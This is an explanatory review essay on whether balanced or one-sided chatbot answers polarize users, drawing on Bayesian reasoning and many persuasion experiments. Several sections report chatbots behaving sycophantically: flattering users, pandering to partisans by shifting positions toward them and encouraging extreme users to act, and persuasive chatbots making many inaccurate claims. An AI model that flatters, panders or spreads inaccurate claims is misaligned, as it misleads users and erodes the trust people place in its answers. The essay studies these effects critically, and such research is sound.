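In the replication, people judged the two studies very differently but showed little sign of moving apart. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, helps explain how both can be true.

Suppose one reader puts the odds that a proposal will work at 4:1 (80 percent) and another puts them at 1:4 (20 percent). Under Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the proposal worked than if it didn't. An assistant gives both readers one argument in favour that should double the odds and one against that should halve them.

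| What each reader does with the unwelcome argument | Reader in favour | Reader against |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it full weight | 4:1 (80%) | 1:4 (20%) |
| Gives it less weight (a factor of 1.5 instead of 2) | 5.3:1 (84%) | 1:5.3 (16%) |
| Ignores it | 8:1 (89%) | 1:8 (11%) |

If two readers who disagree give full weight to equally strong arguments for and against, the arguments cancel out and the gap between the readers' views stays at 60 percentage points. The gap grows to 78 points if each reader ignores the unwelcome argument.

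The middle row shows that a reader who gives an unwelcome argument less weight still moves toward it when it comes alone. After reading only the argument in favour, the reader who starts out against would go from 20 percent to 27 percent. An experiment that shows each person only one argument would find everyone moving toward the argument they read, even if both arguments together would push the same people apart. To settle whether reading both sides drives people apart, an experiment has to show them both sides.

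A reader can also rate an unwelcome study as worse without giving it less weight. Suppose both readers think any study has a 50 percent chance of being sound. A sound study always gets the right answer, and an unsound one gets it half the time. A study then finds that the proposal does not work. The reader in favour should now put the chance that the study is sound at only 29 percent, because it contradicts something they had good reason to believe. The reader against should put it at 62 percent. Yet both should divide their odds that the proposal works by three, since the finding is three times as likely if the proposal fails as if it works. A similar study with the opposite result would then return both readers to their original views. They would disagree sharply about the quality of the two studies, as the students did, without moving any further apart.

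So the ratings of study quality in the death penalty experiments don't show that anyone ignored evidence. Guess and Coppock make the related point that people can update their beliefs in response to evidence they consider poor.

Readers can rationally move further apart when they disagree about what the evidence means. Suppose an assistant mentions a favorable government report on the proposal. One reader trusts the government and thinks such a report is twice as likely if the proposal works, so their odds that it works rise from 4:1 to 8:1. The other believes the government mostly publishes favorable reports about schemes in trouble, so they treat the report as evidence of failure and their odds fall from 1:4 to 1:8. Both have reasoned correctly from their beliefs about the source, a justification that doesn't apply to readers who ignore an argument merely because they dislike its conclusion.

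### Moving in the same direction

Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues from a series of randomized experiments that nearly everyone moves at least a little in the direction of the information they receive. The title refers to opposed groups responding to the same argument in the same direction and by similar amounts, which leaves them as far apart as before. In Guess and Coppock's three experiments, one of which was on gun control, 23 of 24 estimates for supporters and opponents were in the direction of the evidence.

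The effects are usually small. A 2021 draft of the book describes a typical shift as about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, after reading something like an opinion article. Ten days later, between a third and a half of the shift remains.

The draft's example is an article by the Republican senator Rand Paul proposing a flat income tax. The article was a refutational two-sided message because Paul answered the objections that the tax would favour the rich and cause large deficits. In an online sample, reading it raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 points among Democrats on a 7-point scale. In a sample of policy professionals, support rose by 0.52 points among Republicans and 0.29 among Democrats.

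No group moved away from the article's position on average, so Coppock counts this as persuasion in parallel. But Republicans in the online sample moved about twice as far as Democrats, and the two parties were already more than a point apart on the question. If Republicans started out more favourable to the policy, as one would expect, the article widened the gap by more than half a point. That would be polarization even though both groups moved the same way, so a finding that an argument didn't backfire doesn't rule out polarization.

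Coppock also excludes group cues, which are statements about who supports what. Learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. Reminding people of a conflict between groups may be enough to increase disagreement, without any argument. In *Us vs Them*, Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026) drew the attention of a representative sample of 12,960 Americans to an economic or cultural conflict without giving them any news. Disagreement on a range of political issues rose by 8 to 35 percent.

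AI assistants often introduce each side of a balanced answer by naming the people who hold it, with phrases such as "conservatives argue" and "progressives respond". The death penalty reports had no such labels. Labels might polarize readers even if the same arguments without them would not. An experiment could test this by randomly removing the labels from answers.

### Arguments about the issues people care about most

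Researchers who expect polarization can argue that few participants in these studies cared enough about the topic to defend their position. They can point to an experiment that the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge published in 2006. Students with strong views on gun control or affirmative action read impassioned arguments on both sides from real interest groups, and many reported stronger attitudes afterwards.

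Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, addressed this objection by letting participants choose the topic. Participants described an issue they cared deeply about and their position on it. The language model GPT-3 then turned the description into a statement for them to rate. It also wrote four one-sentence arguments for their position and four against. For example, a person who wanted Congress to tackle healthcare costs could read the argument for, that those costs burden many Americans, and the argument against, that some solutions would be unpopular with voters.

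In the first experiment, 1,782 people received four supporting arguments, four opposing arguments or two of each, and wrote down their thoughts about every one. The researchers told some to focus on whether each argument was true, and others to consider what it meant to them given their existing beliefs. Under either instruction, people who saw two of each agreed no more strongly with their own position than those who saw only supporting arguments (differences of −0.015 and −0.022 on a 7-point scale). Among people told to consider what the arguments meant to them, those who saw two of each were also slightly less certain of their position, by 0.88 points out of 100.

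A second experiment measured opinions a week before people read the arguments. The mixed list again did not strengthen positions on average, and it made people who had been told to focus on accuracy a little less certain. These experiments are the closest so far to testing a bare list from an AI assistant, because a model wrote the arguments, which were short and came with no indication of which side was right. However, participants wrote a response to every argument, which few users would do.

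The scales, however, left little room for polarization to appear, because average certainty in the first experiment was already 97 out of 100 and 71 percent of participants gave the highest possible answer. Velez and Liu later devised two measures with more room for increases: how willing people were to make sacrifices for their position, and how willing they were to defend it in settings such as a public interview. They used these measures to test one-sided counterarguments but not mixed lists, so it is still unknown whether a balanced list makes committed people more willing to act on their views.

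The later experiments showed that tone can matter. In the third experiment, reading a passionate but civil rebuttal of their position weakened people's agreement with it by about half a point out of seven, compared with reading an unrelated text. In the fourth, Velez and Liu told the model to write an emotionally charged attack. The reply to a supporter of free public college called the idea "absolutely absurd" and said it was time to "stop expecting handouts". People who read these attacks became more willing to bear costs for their position (by 0.18 points) and to defend it (by 0.19 points).

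A fifth experiment compared hostile and civil counterarguments. Hostile ones again increased people's willingness to bear costs, by 0.20 points, but not their willingness to defend their position. Civil ones reduced willingness to defend it by 0.22 points. They also raised willingness to bear costs by 0.09 points, but that increase could be due to chance, and so could the difference between it and the increase from hostile ones. The evidence that hostile attacks can harden opinions is therefore stronger than the evidence that their hostility is the cause. Assistants rarely write hostile arguments unless asked, and a polite list of pros and cons is much closer to the material that produced no polarization.

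### Balanced briefings with discussion

In deliberative polls, organizers gather a cross-section of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators. Participants also question experts, and they answer the same survey before and after. In America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of American voters, the gaps between Republicans and Democrats shrank on many of the most divisive issues.

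The result shows that people can read and hear both sides of a divisive question and finish closer together, but not how much the briefing contributed. Participants also met people from the other party, talked with a moderator present, heard experts answer questions and spent far longer on the issues than they would have at home. Comparing them with people who stayed at home can measure only the combined effect. To isolate the effect of the briefing, organizers would have to give some people the briefing and nothing else.

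Discussion can also change opinions for reasons unrelated to the arguments. *Deliberative Distortions?* names three possibilities: members of a group may converge on the same attitude, become more extreme on the side where the group began, or move toward the views of members who are male, better educated or richer. Convergence would shrink a partisan gap even if nobody had read the briefing, while a shift toward the extreme could conceal some of the briefing's benefit. A user reading a chatbot's answer alone has no group to conform to, so comparisons between chatbots and deliberative polls need to separate the effect of the information from that of being in a group.

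## What do balanced and ordinary chatbot answers do to attitudes?

If deliberative polls can bring opposed groups closer together, conversations with a chatbot might do the same. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested this idea on 4,088 people in the United States, who rated policy proposals before and after talking with an AI model. All 65 proposals came from earlier deliberative polls, so the researchers could compare a chatbot's effect with a poll's on the same question.

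### Ordinary conversations about policy

Each participant talked with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers wanted to study the models' ordinary behaviour, so they did not ask the models to present both sides. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, the only instruction they gave the models discussing policy was to keep their name and maker secret. Participants could open with a ready-made message asking the model to be a discussion partner while they explored their own views. A model might answer with a list of pros and cons, a question or an opinion. The experiment compared the models with each other, not balanced replies with slanted ones.

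About a quarter of participants, the control group, talked with the same models about travel. The rest discussed one of 12 policy topics for about ten minutes, sending 6.6 messages on average.

About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on proposals about US politics, such as taxes and voting rules, and 1.30 points on proposals about how chatbots should behave. These averages count movement in either direction. If one person goes from 6 to 7 and another from 6 to 5, each contributes a full point, although their average opinion is still 6.

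The averages also include the small random changes that appear whenever people answer a question twice, because the researchers did not subtract the control group's average change. In a separate comparison, views shifted significantly more after the policy conversations than after the travel conversations. The policy conversations therefore had some effect, but it was smaller than the averages of 0.94 and 1.30.

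For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after chatbot conversations with the average change in the original deliberative poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support among chatbot users too, both on US politics (p = 0.02) and on chatbot behaviour (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such match, so discussing the issue seems to have caused it. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' influence was broadly desirable, because many people would accept a deliberative poll as a fair process. But average changes do not show whether disagreement among users grew or shrank.

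### Why a wider spread does not establish polarization

In the deliberative polls, opinions became less spread out, with the standard deviation of ratings falling by 0.13. After the chatbot conversations, it rose by 0.11 on US politics and 0.10 on chatbot behaviour. This rise is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01), but the comparison with the control group is only weak evidence that discussing policy affects the spread (p = 0.07). If it had no effect, a difference this large would still appear about 7 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold.

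Even a real rise of 0.1 in the standard deviation would be small and hard to interpret. Suppose ratings average 5, with a standard deviation of 3 at the start. The rise could mean that everyone moved slightly away from the average, so that a person at 8 ended at 8.1. It could also mean that 15 people in every 100 moved from 5 to either 3 or 7, and nobody else moved. In that case, committed people would be no more extreme, but some undecided people would have formed a mild opinion, which Kuhn and Lao called "articulating a position".

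The second explanation is plausible because about half of the proposals concerned chatbot behaviour, on which many people probably had no settled view. But the spread rose just as much on US politics, where more people had presumably made up their minds. Reporting the average distance from the midpoint separately for people who began undecided and people who began with a strong view would help to settle the question.

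As in Guess and Coppock's minimum wage experiment, a wider spread does not show that opposed groups moved apart, so Hewitt and colleagues also compared Democrats with Republicans. The gap between the two parties' average ratings grew by only 0.03 points after the chatbot conversations (p = 0.71), whereas it had shrunk by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls.

By a rough calculation from the p-value, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.1 to a rise of about 0.2. The conversations probably did not push the parties far apart, but they did not bring them together as the polls had. Party is an imperfect stand-in for people's positions. Democrats and Republicans may hardly differ on whether a chatbot should have a human-like personality, for example, and supporters and opponents of the idea could move apart without changing the gap between the parties.

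The researchers suggest that sycophancy may explain why the chatbots did not reduce disagreement, since a model may agree with a user more readily than a political opponent would. Their data do not confirm this, and the polls differed from a chat in many other ways.

The six models did not differ reliably in their effects on opinion on any topic, although participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities, such as how accurate and enjoyable it was. If giving both sides strongly affected readers, models that did it more often should have had different effects from models that did it less often. This is only weak evidence against a strong effect, because the researchers did not report how often each model gave both sides.

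### A chatbot told to give both sides

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Tianqi Song and colleagues report an experiment on economic growth and the environment in which they explicitly instructed one of three chatbots to be balanced. Each time participants made an argument, this chatbot replied with one argument supporting theirs and one opposing it. All three chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model.

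The balanced chatbot's replies were close to a bare list, but participants gave their own view and a reason for it before the chatbot replied. Each exchange therefore contained two points on their side and one against. An assistant answering a neutral question would not start from the user's argument.

The researchers recorded whether each person agreed, disagreed or had no clear stance, both before and after the chat.

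| Chatbot | Participants | Changed stance |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 9 (31%) |
| Always disagreed | 27 | 16 (59%) |
| Always agreed | 27 | 9 (33%) |

People changed their stance more often after talking with the chatbot that disagreed than with the balanced one (p < 0.05). The balanced chatbot and the one that always agreed had almost identical results. The difference between the chatbot that disagreed and the one that agreed could be due to chance. It is marked as significant in a summary table but not in the main text, and the counts support the main text, with a p-value of about 0.06.

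A change of stance differs from a change in extremity. Moving from mild agreement to total conviction does not count as a change of stance, but moving from agreement to uncertainty does, even though the person has become less extreme. The 31 percent who changed after the balanced chat could therefore include people who became more moderate, formed an opinion or switched sides.

The study also had no group that answered the question twice without talking to a chatbot, so some of the 31 percent might have changed their answers anyway. That rate may look high because Song and colleagues had expected balanced arguments to change few opinions or none. With only 29 people, the true rate for the balanced chatbot could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 49 percent. All the participants were students, and they discussed only one topic.

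After the chat, participants discussed the same topic with a member of the research team, who disagreed with them at first and then gradually moved toward agreement. If the balanced chatbot had hardened people's views, they might have argued more with the researcher. Participants who had used the balanced chatbot expressed disagreement in 11 percent of exchanges, compared with 14 percent for those whose chatbot had disagreed with them and 12 percent for those whose chatbot had agreed. These differences are well within what chance could produce, so there is no sign that balanced arguments made people more combative.

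Participants trusted the chatbot that disagreed with them less than the balanced and agreeable ones, even though it changed the most minds. Trust in an assistant is therefore a poor guide to how much it influences people.

### A balanced choice of news

Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) studied trust directly in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*. Their chatbot, Infobot, showed users the headlines of eight news articles about climate change and summarized any article they chose. Four articles supported climate action and four opposed it. Two of the opposing articles described a secret plot by powerful people.

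Users had to read at least four summaries from a balanced menu. They could choose summaries from only one side, but most seem to have read a mix. Participants in the first study opened 395 mainstream summaries and 315 alternative ones, and people with strong conspiracy beliefs chose the two kinds in about the same proportions as everyone else.

The first study compared 84 Americans who scored high on a general measure of conspiracy belief with 93 who scored low. The high scorers trusted Infobot more (5.48 to 4.39 on a 7-point scale), although the researchers had expected them to trust it less. They were also more eager to use such a chatbot again (5.86 to 4.05). *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) reports the same pattern in a second study, which selected 58 people by their beliefs about climate conspiracies.

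These results do not show that balance caused the trust, because everyone used the same chatbot, with no one-sided version for comparison. Participants had also read beforehand that news chatbots present "a balanced selection of news items", so they may have been rating that description as well as their experience. The high scorers in the first study were much younger, and younger people may simply like chatbots more.

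Dolan reports that, according to the researchers, conspiracy believers felt Infobot treated their views fairly by placing them next to mainstream science. The first study gives this explanation little support, because high and low scorers did not differ in how strongly they believed humans cause global warming. The second study is a better test, but it included only 23 people with strong climate conspiracy beliefs.

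Dubey sees a danger in the chatbot's appeal. Climate scientists do not seriously dispute that warming is real, yet Infobot gave both kinds of article equal space. Dubey told Dolan that this risks a false equivalence, and that careless use of the same approach could "end up legitimising misinformation". The experiments could not detect such an effect because the researchers did not measure people's views on climate change before and after they used the chatbot. False equivalence in an appealing chatbot is still worrying, because people may be more inclined to believe weak claims from a source they trust.

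### Political knowledge after chatbots and internet search

In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the 2024 general election. They estimate that 13 percent of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice.

They then ran an experiment in which 1,147 people researched political questions with either a chatbot or an internet search engine. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Mistral, and they were not instructed to be balanced. Each person researched two of four issues (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19), and the other two showed how much people's answers changed without research.

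Doing research with chatbots or search increased people's belief in true statements and reduced their belief in false ones. The estimated effect was 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02, with a 95 percent range from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the two methods work equally well. Their data fit that conclusion but do not prove it, because the range extends well beyond the difference of 0.05 in either direction that they had decided in advance was negligible. Chatbots could still be moderately better or worse than search.

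The experiment also measured political opinions. People who researched an issue came to agree slightly more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. Because the shift appeared in both groups, it may come from the information available on these issues or from the choice of statements, rather than from biased chatbots.

One outcome, called "extremism change", measures how often people's answers crossed 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, rather than how far those answers were from the midpoint. Moving from 3 to 4 counts as a change, although both answers are mild, while moving from 5 to 7 does not. Chatbots and search had similar effects on this measure, but that does not show whether either made people more extreme.

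### When the user argues back

Most of these experiments treat the assistant's position as fixed, but a chatbot's replies can change as the user responds. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured how the positions of both the user and the chatbot changed. They recruited 266 people in the United States and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether parents should track their children with GPS. GPT-4o then argued against the participant's position for at least ten minutes.

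The chatbot was therefore meant to argue against participants, not to give balanced replies. Some participants talked with a standard version and others with a personalized version that had information about their background and opinions. A control group read a single opposing statement and could search the web. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement again, and the researchers had the model rate its own position based on the conversation.

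| Group | Average change in the person's rating | Average change in the model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing statement | 0.75 | (fixed text) |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Jiang and colleagues found that talking with a chatbot changed people's opinions no more, within the margin of error, than reading a statement did. They conclude that opinions barely shifted, but ratings in every group moved by an average of about three quarters of a point or more on a 5-point scale, counting movement in either direction. Some of that movement may be random variation, and some participants may have become firmer in their original view.

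With the standard chatbot, the gap between the person's position and the model's shrank from 3.46 to 1.71 points, and the model moved further than the person. The model was responsible for most of the narrowing in 44 of the 84 conversations, and the person in 22. On average, the model moved from opposing the user to near neutral, without switching to the user's side.

The researchers interpret this as over-alignment, meaning the model shifted too readily toward the user's view. But GPT-4o had instructions to take a strong stance, and it may instead have drifted back toward its usual, more moderate position as the conversation went on. Researchers could test this by having the model argue the same position with a partner who expresses no opinion. If it still drifts to the middle, the user's view is not the cause.

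Participants noticed the gap had narrowed but underestimated how much. They perceived a narrowing of 2.3 points out of a possible 8, while the measured narrowing was about 1.8 out of a possible 4. An assistant that starts with a balanced answer might also shift toward the user's view over a few replies without the user fully noticing, but the experiment did not test this because its chatbot started on the opposite side.

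### Pulling users to the middle or following them

Two analyses from March 2026 seem to disagree about what chatbots do with political partisans. Neither measured the attitudes of real people.

In the Financial Times article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch argued that chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions. On average, Grok steered conversations toward the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek toward the centre-left. The overall effect on hardliners of either side was moderating, even when the chatbot knew the user's politics. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories, such as claims of rigged elections. The analysis drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026).

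James Rosen-Birch criticized the method in UnHerd (2026). By his account, the users in the analysis were AI models, some with opinions taken from the survey. To estimate a user's final opinion, Burn-Murdoch averaged the user's starting position, weighted at 80 percent, and the chatbot's reply, weighted at 20 percent.

On a scale from −3 to +3, a user at 3 would end at 2.5 after a reply at 0.5, or at 2.8 after a reply at 2. Under this formula, a hardliner becomes more moderate whenever the reply is less extreme than their own view, and a user at the end of the scale can never become more extreme. The analysis therefore shows where the chatbots' replies stand relative to partisans, but only assumes that people move toward those replies.

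Burn-Murdoch cited an experiment on AI persuasion to support the 20 percent figure. Rosen-Birch objects that the models in that experiment were instructed to persuade people, so their effects should not be used to estimate the effects of ordinary conversations. A weight below 20 percent would reduce the predicted moderation without reversing it. But if moderate replies made people harden their positions, the predicted direction would also be wrong.

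The results from real people fit the formula poorly, which gives a reason to doubt that chatbots moderate people as much as it predicts. If everyone moved a fifth of the way toward the same position, the spread of opinions would shrink by a fifth, for example from a standard deviation of 3 to 2.4. Hewitt and colleagues found that the spread rose slightly after conversations with several of the same companies' models. The comparison is not exact, because replies that vary with the user would shrink the spread by less.

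Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, reached a more worrying conclusion. They had the model DeepSeek-V3.2 play five kinds of political user, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, each in confrontational, curious and sympathetic tones. These simulated users talked with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety.

*AI Pandering* reports in its abstract that the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to users with different politics and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest with the most extreme users, and the chatbots sometimes encouraged them to act on their views.

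The simulated users put a lot of pressure on the chatbots because they were told to convince the other party, and to end the chat once they had succeeded or decided they never would. The 60 to 90 percent figure is more informative about users determined to win an argument than about people who ask an assistant for the pros and cons of a policy. Those people may never argue with the answer, so the figure may not apply to them.

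Columbia Journalism Review describes research at MIT and Penn State that used the conversations of 38 real people. Chatbots with a memory of earlier conversations sometimes reflected users' political beliefs back to them. Such a chatbot could move toward a user's views without any debate.

The two analyses can both be right about the chatbots' replies, because Bisbee and colleagues measure how the chatbot's position changes, while Burn-Murdoch compares it with the user's. Suppose a hardliner is at 3 and the chatbot's replies start at 0 but reach 1.5 after some argument. Bisbee and colleagues would record that the chatbot has moved toward the user. Burn-Murdoch's formula would put the user at 2.7, down from 3, because a reply at 1.5 is still more moderate than the user's view.

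Neither can show how a real hardliner would react to a reply at 1.5. The person might find it more moderate than their usual sources and soften their view a little, or might take the chatbot's partial agreement as proof that they were right.

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two US experiments in which persuasion by a chatbot reduced participants' polarization on the Ukraine war and immigration policy. In the first experiment, polarization fell by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted for a month. But the chatbot was instructed to persuade people, unlike an assistant that lists pros and cons.

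A more direct experiment would combine parts of these designs. Some participants would receive a bare list of pros and cons from an assistant and then continue the conversation as they liked, while a control group talked about travel. Researchers would score each reply for balance and measure how far participants' ratings were from the midpoint before and after the conversation. This would show whether the replies stay balanced when the user argues and whether the user becomes more extreme. The experiment would have to be large, because reliably detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 1,600 people in each group. Only 29 people talked with Song and colleagues' balanced chatbot.

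## How far do one-sided chatbots move people?

In experiments with tens of thousands of people, researchers have measured how far chatbots that argue for one side can change opinions. The results give a rough upper limit on the effect of a balanced answer. Some experiments also add or remove features such as facts and flattery, which helps explain what causes the effect.

### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

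*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which position to argue for and gave it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or citing evidence. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

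Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points toward the model's position. People who disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points. A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained. For comparison, Coppock puts the typical effect of reading something like an opinion article at about five points.

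Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message from the same model instead of talking with it. With GPT-4o, the conversation moved people 2.94 points more than the message did, a 41 percent advantage, so the message alone must have moved them about seven points. The effect for GPT-4.5 was almost the same. Many assistant replies are about 200 words long, so seven points is a better benchmark for a single answer than 9.4. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, so the extra effect of conversation is less certain than the effect of the text.

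These results apply to issues that divide opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues chose their first ten issues partly because public support was moderate, which left room for ratings to move either way. A chatbot arguing for an act that nearly everyone condemns might have a much smaller effect, or a larger one if few people have heard the case for it.

A one-sided chatbot can shift average opinion a lot and still bring people closer together if it argues the same side to everyone. If people who disagreed with the position moved 15.2 points and the overall average was 9.4, everyone else must have moved less than 9.4 on average. Opponents therefore ended up closer to supporters, though partly because supporters near the top of the scale had little room to move. Walter's chatbots, which reduced polarization over the Ukraine war and immigration, were also designed to persuade. The risk of polarization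 is greater when each user hears arguments for their own side.

### Opposed and aligned voters

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Each participant talked with a chatbot that supported one of two leading candidates, then rated their preference between the two on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some of the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence.

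| Election | Participants | Gap between the two chatbots' effects | Gap without facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points | not tested |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

The gaps are not directly comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' 9.4 points, because both groups of voters talked to a persuasive chatbot. If the two chatbots in each country were equally effective, each moved people about five points in Canada and about one and a half points in the United States.

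Preferences changed mostly among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that pro-Trump chatbots pulled Harris voters toward Trump, and pro-Harris chatbots pulled Trump voters toward Harris. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate had less room to change their preference, but in the United States they became more likely to say they would vote. Trump supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.2 points higher after talking with the pro-Trump chatbot than after the pro-Harris one. The corresponding difference for Harris supporters was 2.1 points.

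Measuring only attitudes would have missed this second effect, especially among people already at the top of the scale. But the effect was less consistent elsewhere. In the main comparisons, supporters of the centrist candidate in Poland became 4.4 points more likely to vote, while supporters of his rival and of both Canadian candidates showed no reliable change.

The same team ran a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize some psychedelic drugs. People with strong views either talked with a chatbot that argued against them or joined a control group. Among 99 strong opponents, support ended 14.8 points higher with the chatbot than in the control group. Among 209 strong supporters, it ended 5.6 points lower. The first estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range from 6 to 24 points. Still, both groups became more moderate after hearing only arguments against their view,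 which make up half of a balanced answer.

Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. The warning might have made some people wary. Volunteers in a study may also pay more attention to political arguments than most people would at home.

### What facts contribute

Some of the best evidence on how chatbots persuade comes from experiments in which researchers told a chatbot to avoid facts and evidence. This cut its effect by more than half in Canada and by more than three quarters in Poland. The researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot with or without this instruction, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the drop. But avoiding facts may also make a chatbot vaguer or less credible, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the facts themselves.

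Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that telling a chatbot to focus on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible. They also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade better, and each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points. Differences in the number of claims accounted for an estimated 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across the versions they tested. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

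Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate, but when models concentrated on information, they made more claims and got a larger share of them wrong. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, claims rose from fewer than 10 to more than 25 per conversation, and the share rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would move people 15.9 points and get nearly 30 percent of its claims wrong.

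The errors may not have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conversations, they found no sign that false claims persuaded better than true ones after accounting for the total number of claims. Few people can check 25 claims in nine minutes, and they seem to respond to the amount of apparent evidence.

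A balanced answer can also contain many facts, but they support different sides. If each side's facts have about the same effect, most of the movement should cancel out. An answer that listed many benefits and few drawbacks would still shift users in favor, even if the assistant never recommended anything.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

In most of the experiments so far, the chatbot's position did not depend on what the user thought. A sycophantic chatbot instead agrees with the user, so supporters and opponents of a policy hear different arguments. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of this in three experiments with 3,285 people.

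In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. One group's chatbot affirmed their views on gun control, another's questioned them, and a third's had no special instructions. The control group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

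Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the sycophantic chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, which surprised the researchers. That chatbot was the closest of the three to an assistant's usual behaviour, although nobody told it to give both sides.

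According to the paper's abstract, disagreeable chatbots made people's attitudes less extreme, but a later review of the same work says only that sycophantic and disagreeable versions "sometimes" shifted attitudes. Talking to a disagreeable chatbot probably made people slightly more moderate than chatting about pets did, but perhaps not on every issue or with every model.

The third experiment separated the effects of facts and validation. Some sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots gave facts to support their side, while others only agreed or disagreed. People who talked with the sycophantic version ended up more extreme than people who talked with the disagreeable one when the chatbots gave facts, but there was no significant difference when they didn't. Rathje and colleagues conclude that the one-sided choice of facts drove extremity, while validation drove enjoyment. But comparing the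 two versions doesn't show how much of the difference came from facts supporting people's views making them more extreme, and how much came from opposing facts making them less extreme.

That result is encouraging for balanced answers, which include facts or arguments from the other side. It also suggests that a polite tone does little harm by itself. But users might not recognize the benefit, because participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Someone with a strong view might see a balanced answer as slanted because half of it contradicts that view.

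Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found less sign of an effect on opinions. They had 200 people discuss a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and social media moderation with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions. People who used the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence than those who used the ordinary one, and they rated it less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy.

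With about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a change of two or three points. It also counted how often people changed their minds, which doesn't show whether they became more extreme. The results therefore do not rule out effects as small as those Rathje and colleagues found.

### Why selected evidence can mislead a careful reader

One-sided evidence can make people overconfident even if they reason well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested this with a puzzle in which people try to find the hidden rule behind a set of numbers. An AI meant to be helpful may offer examples that fit the user's guess instead of examples drawn from everything the rule allows.

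Suppose a user thinks a rule is equally likely to allow only even numbers or any whole number. If examples are drawn at random from the numbers the rule allows, an even number is certain under the first rule and has a 50 percent chance under the second. Each even example should therefore double the odds in favour of the first rule. After three, the odds are 8:1, a probability of about 89 percent.

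If any number is allowed but the AI picks three even numbers because they match the user's guess, the user's confidence rises to 89 percent even though the guess is wrong. Three random examples would have included at least one odd number seven times out of eight, and a single odd number would have disproved the guess. The user did the arithmetic correctly but mistakenly treated selected examples as random ones.

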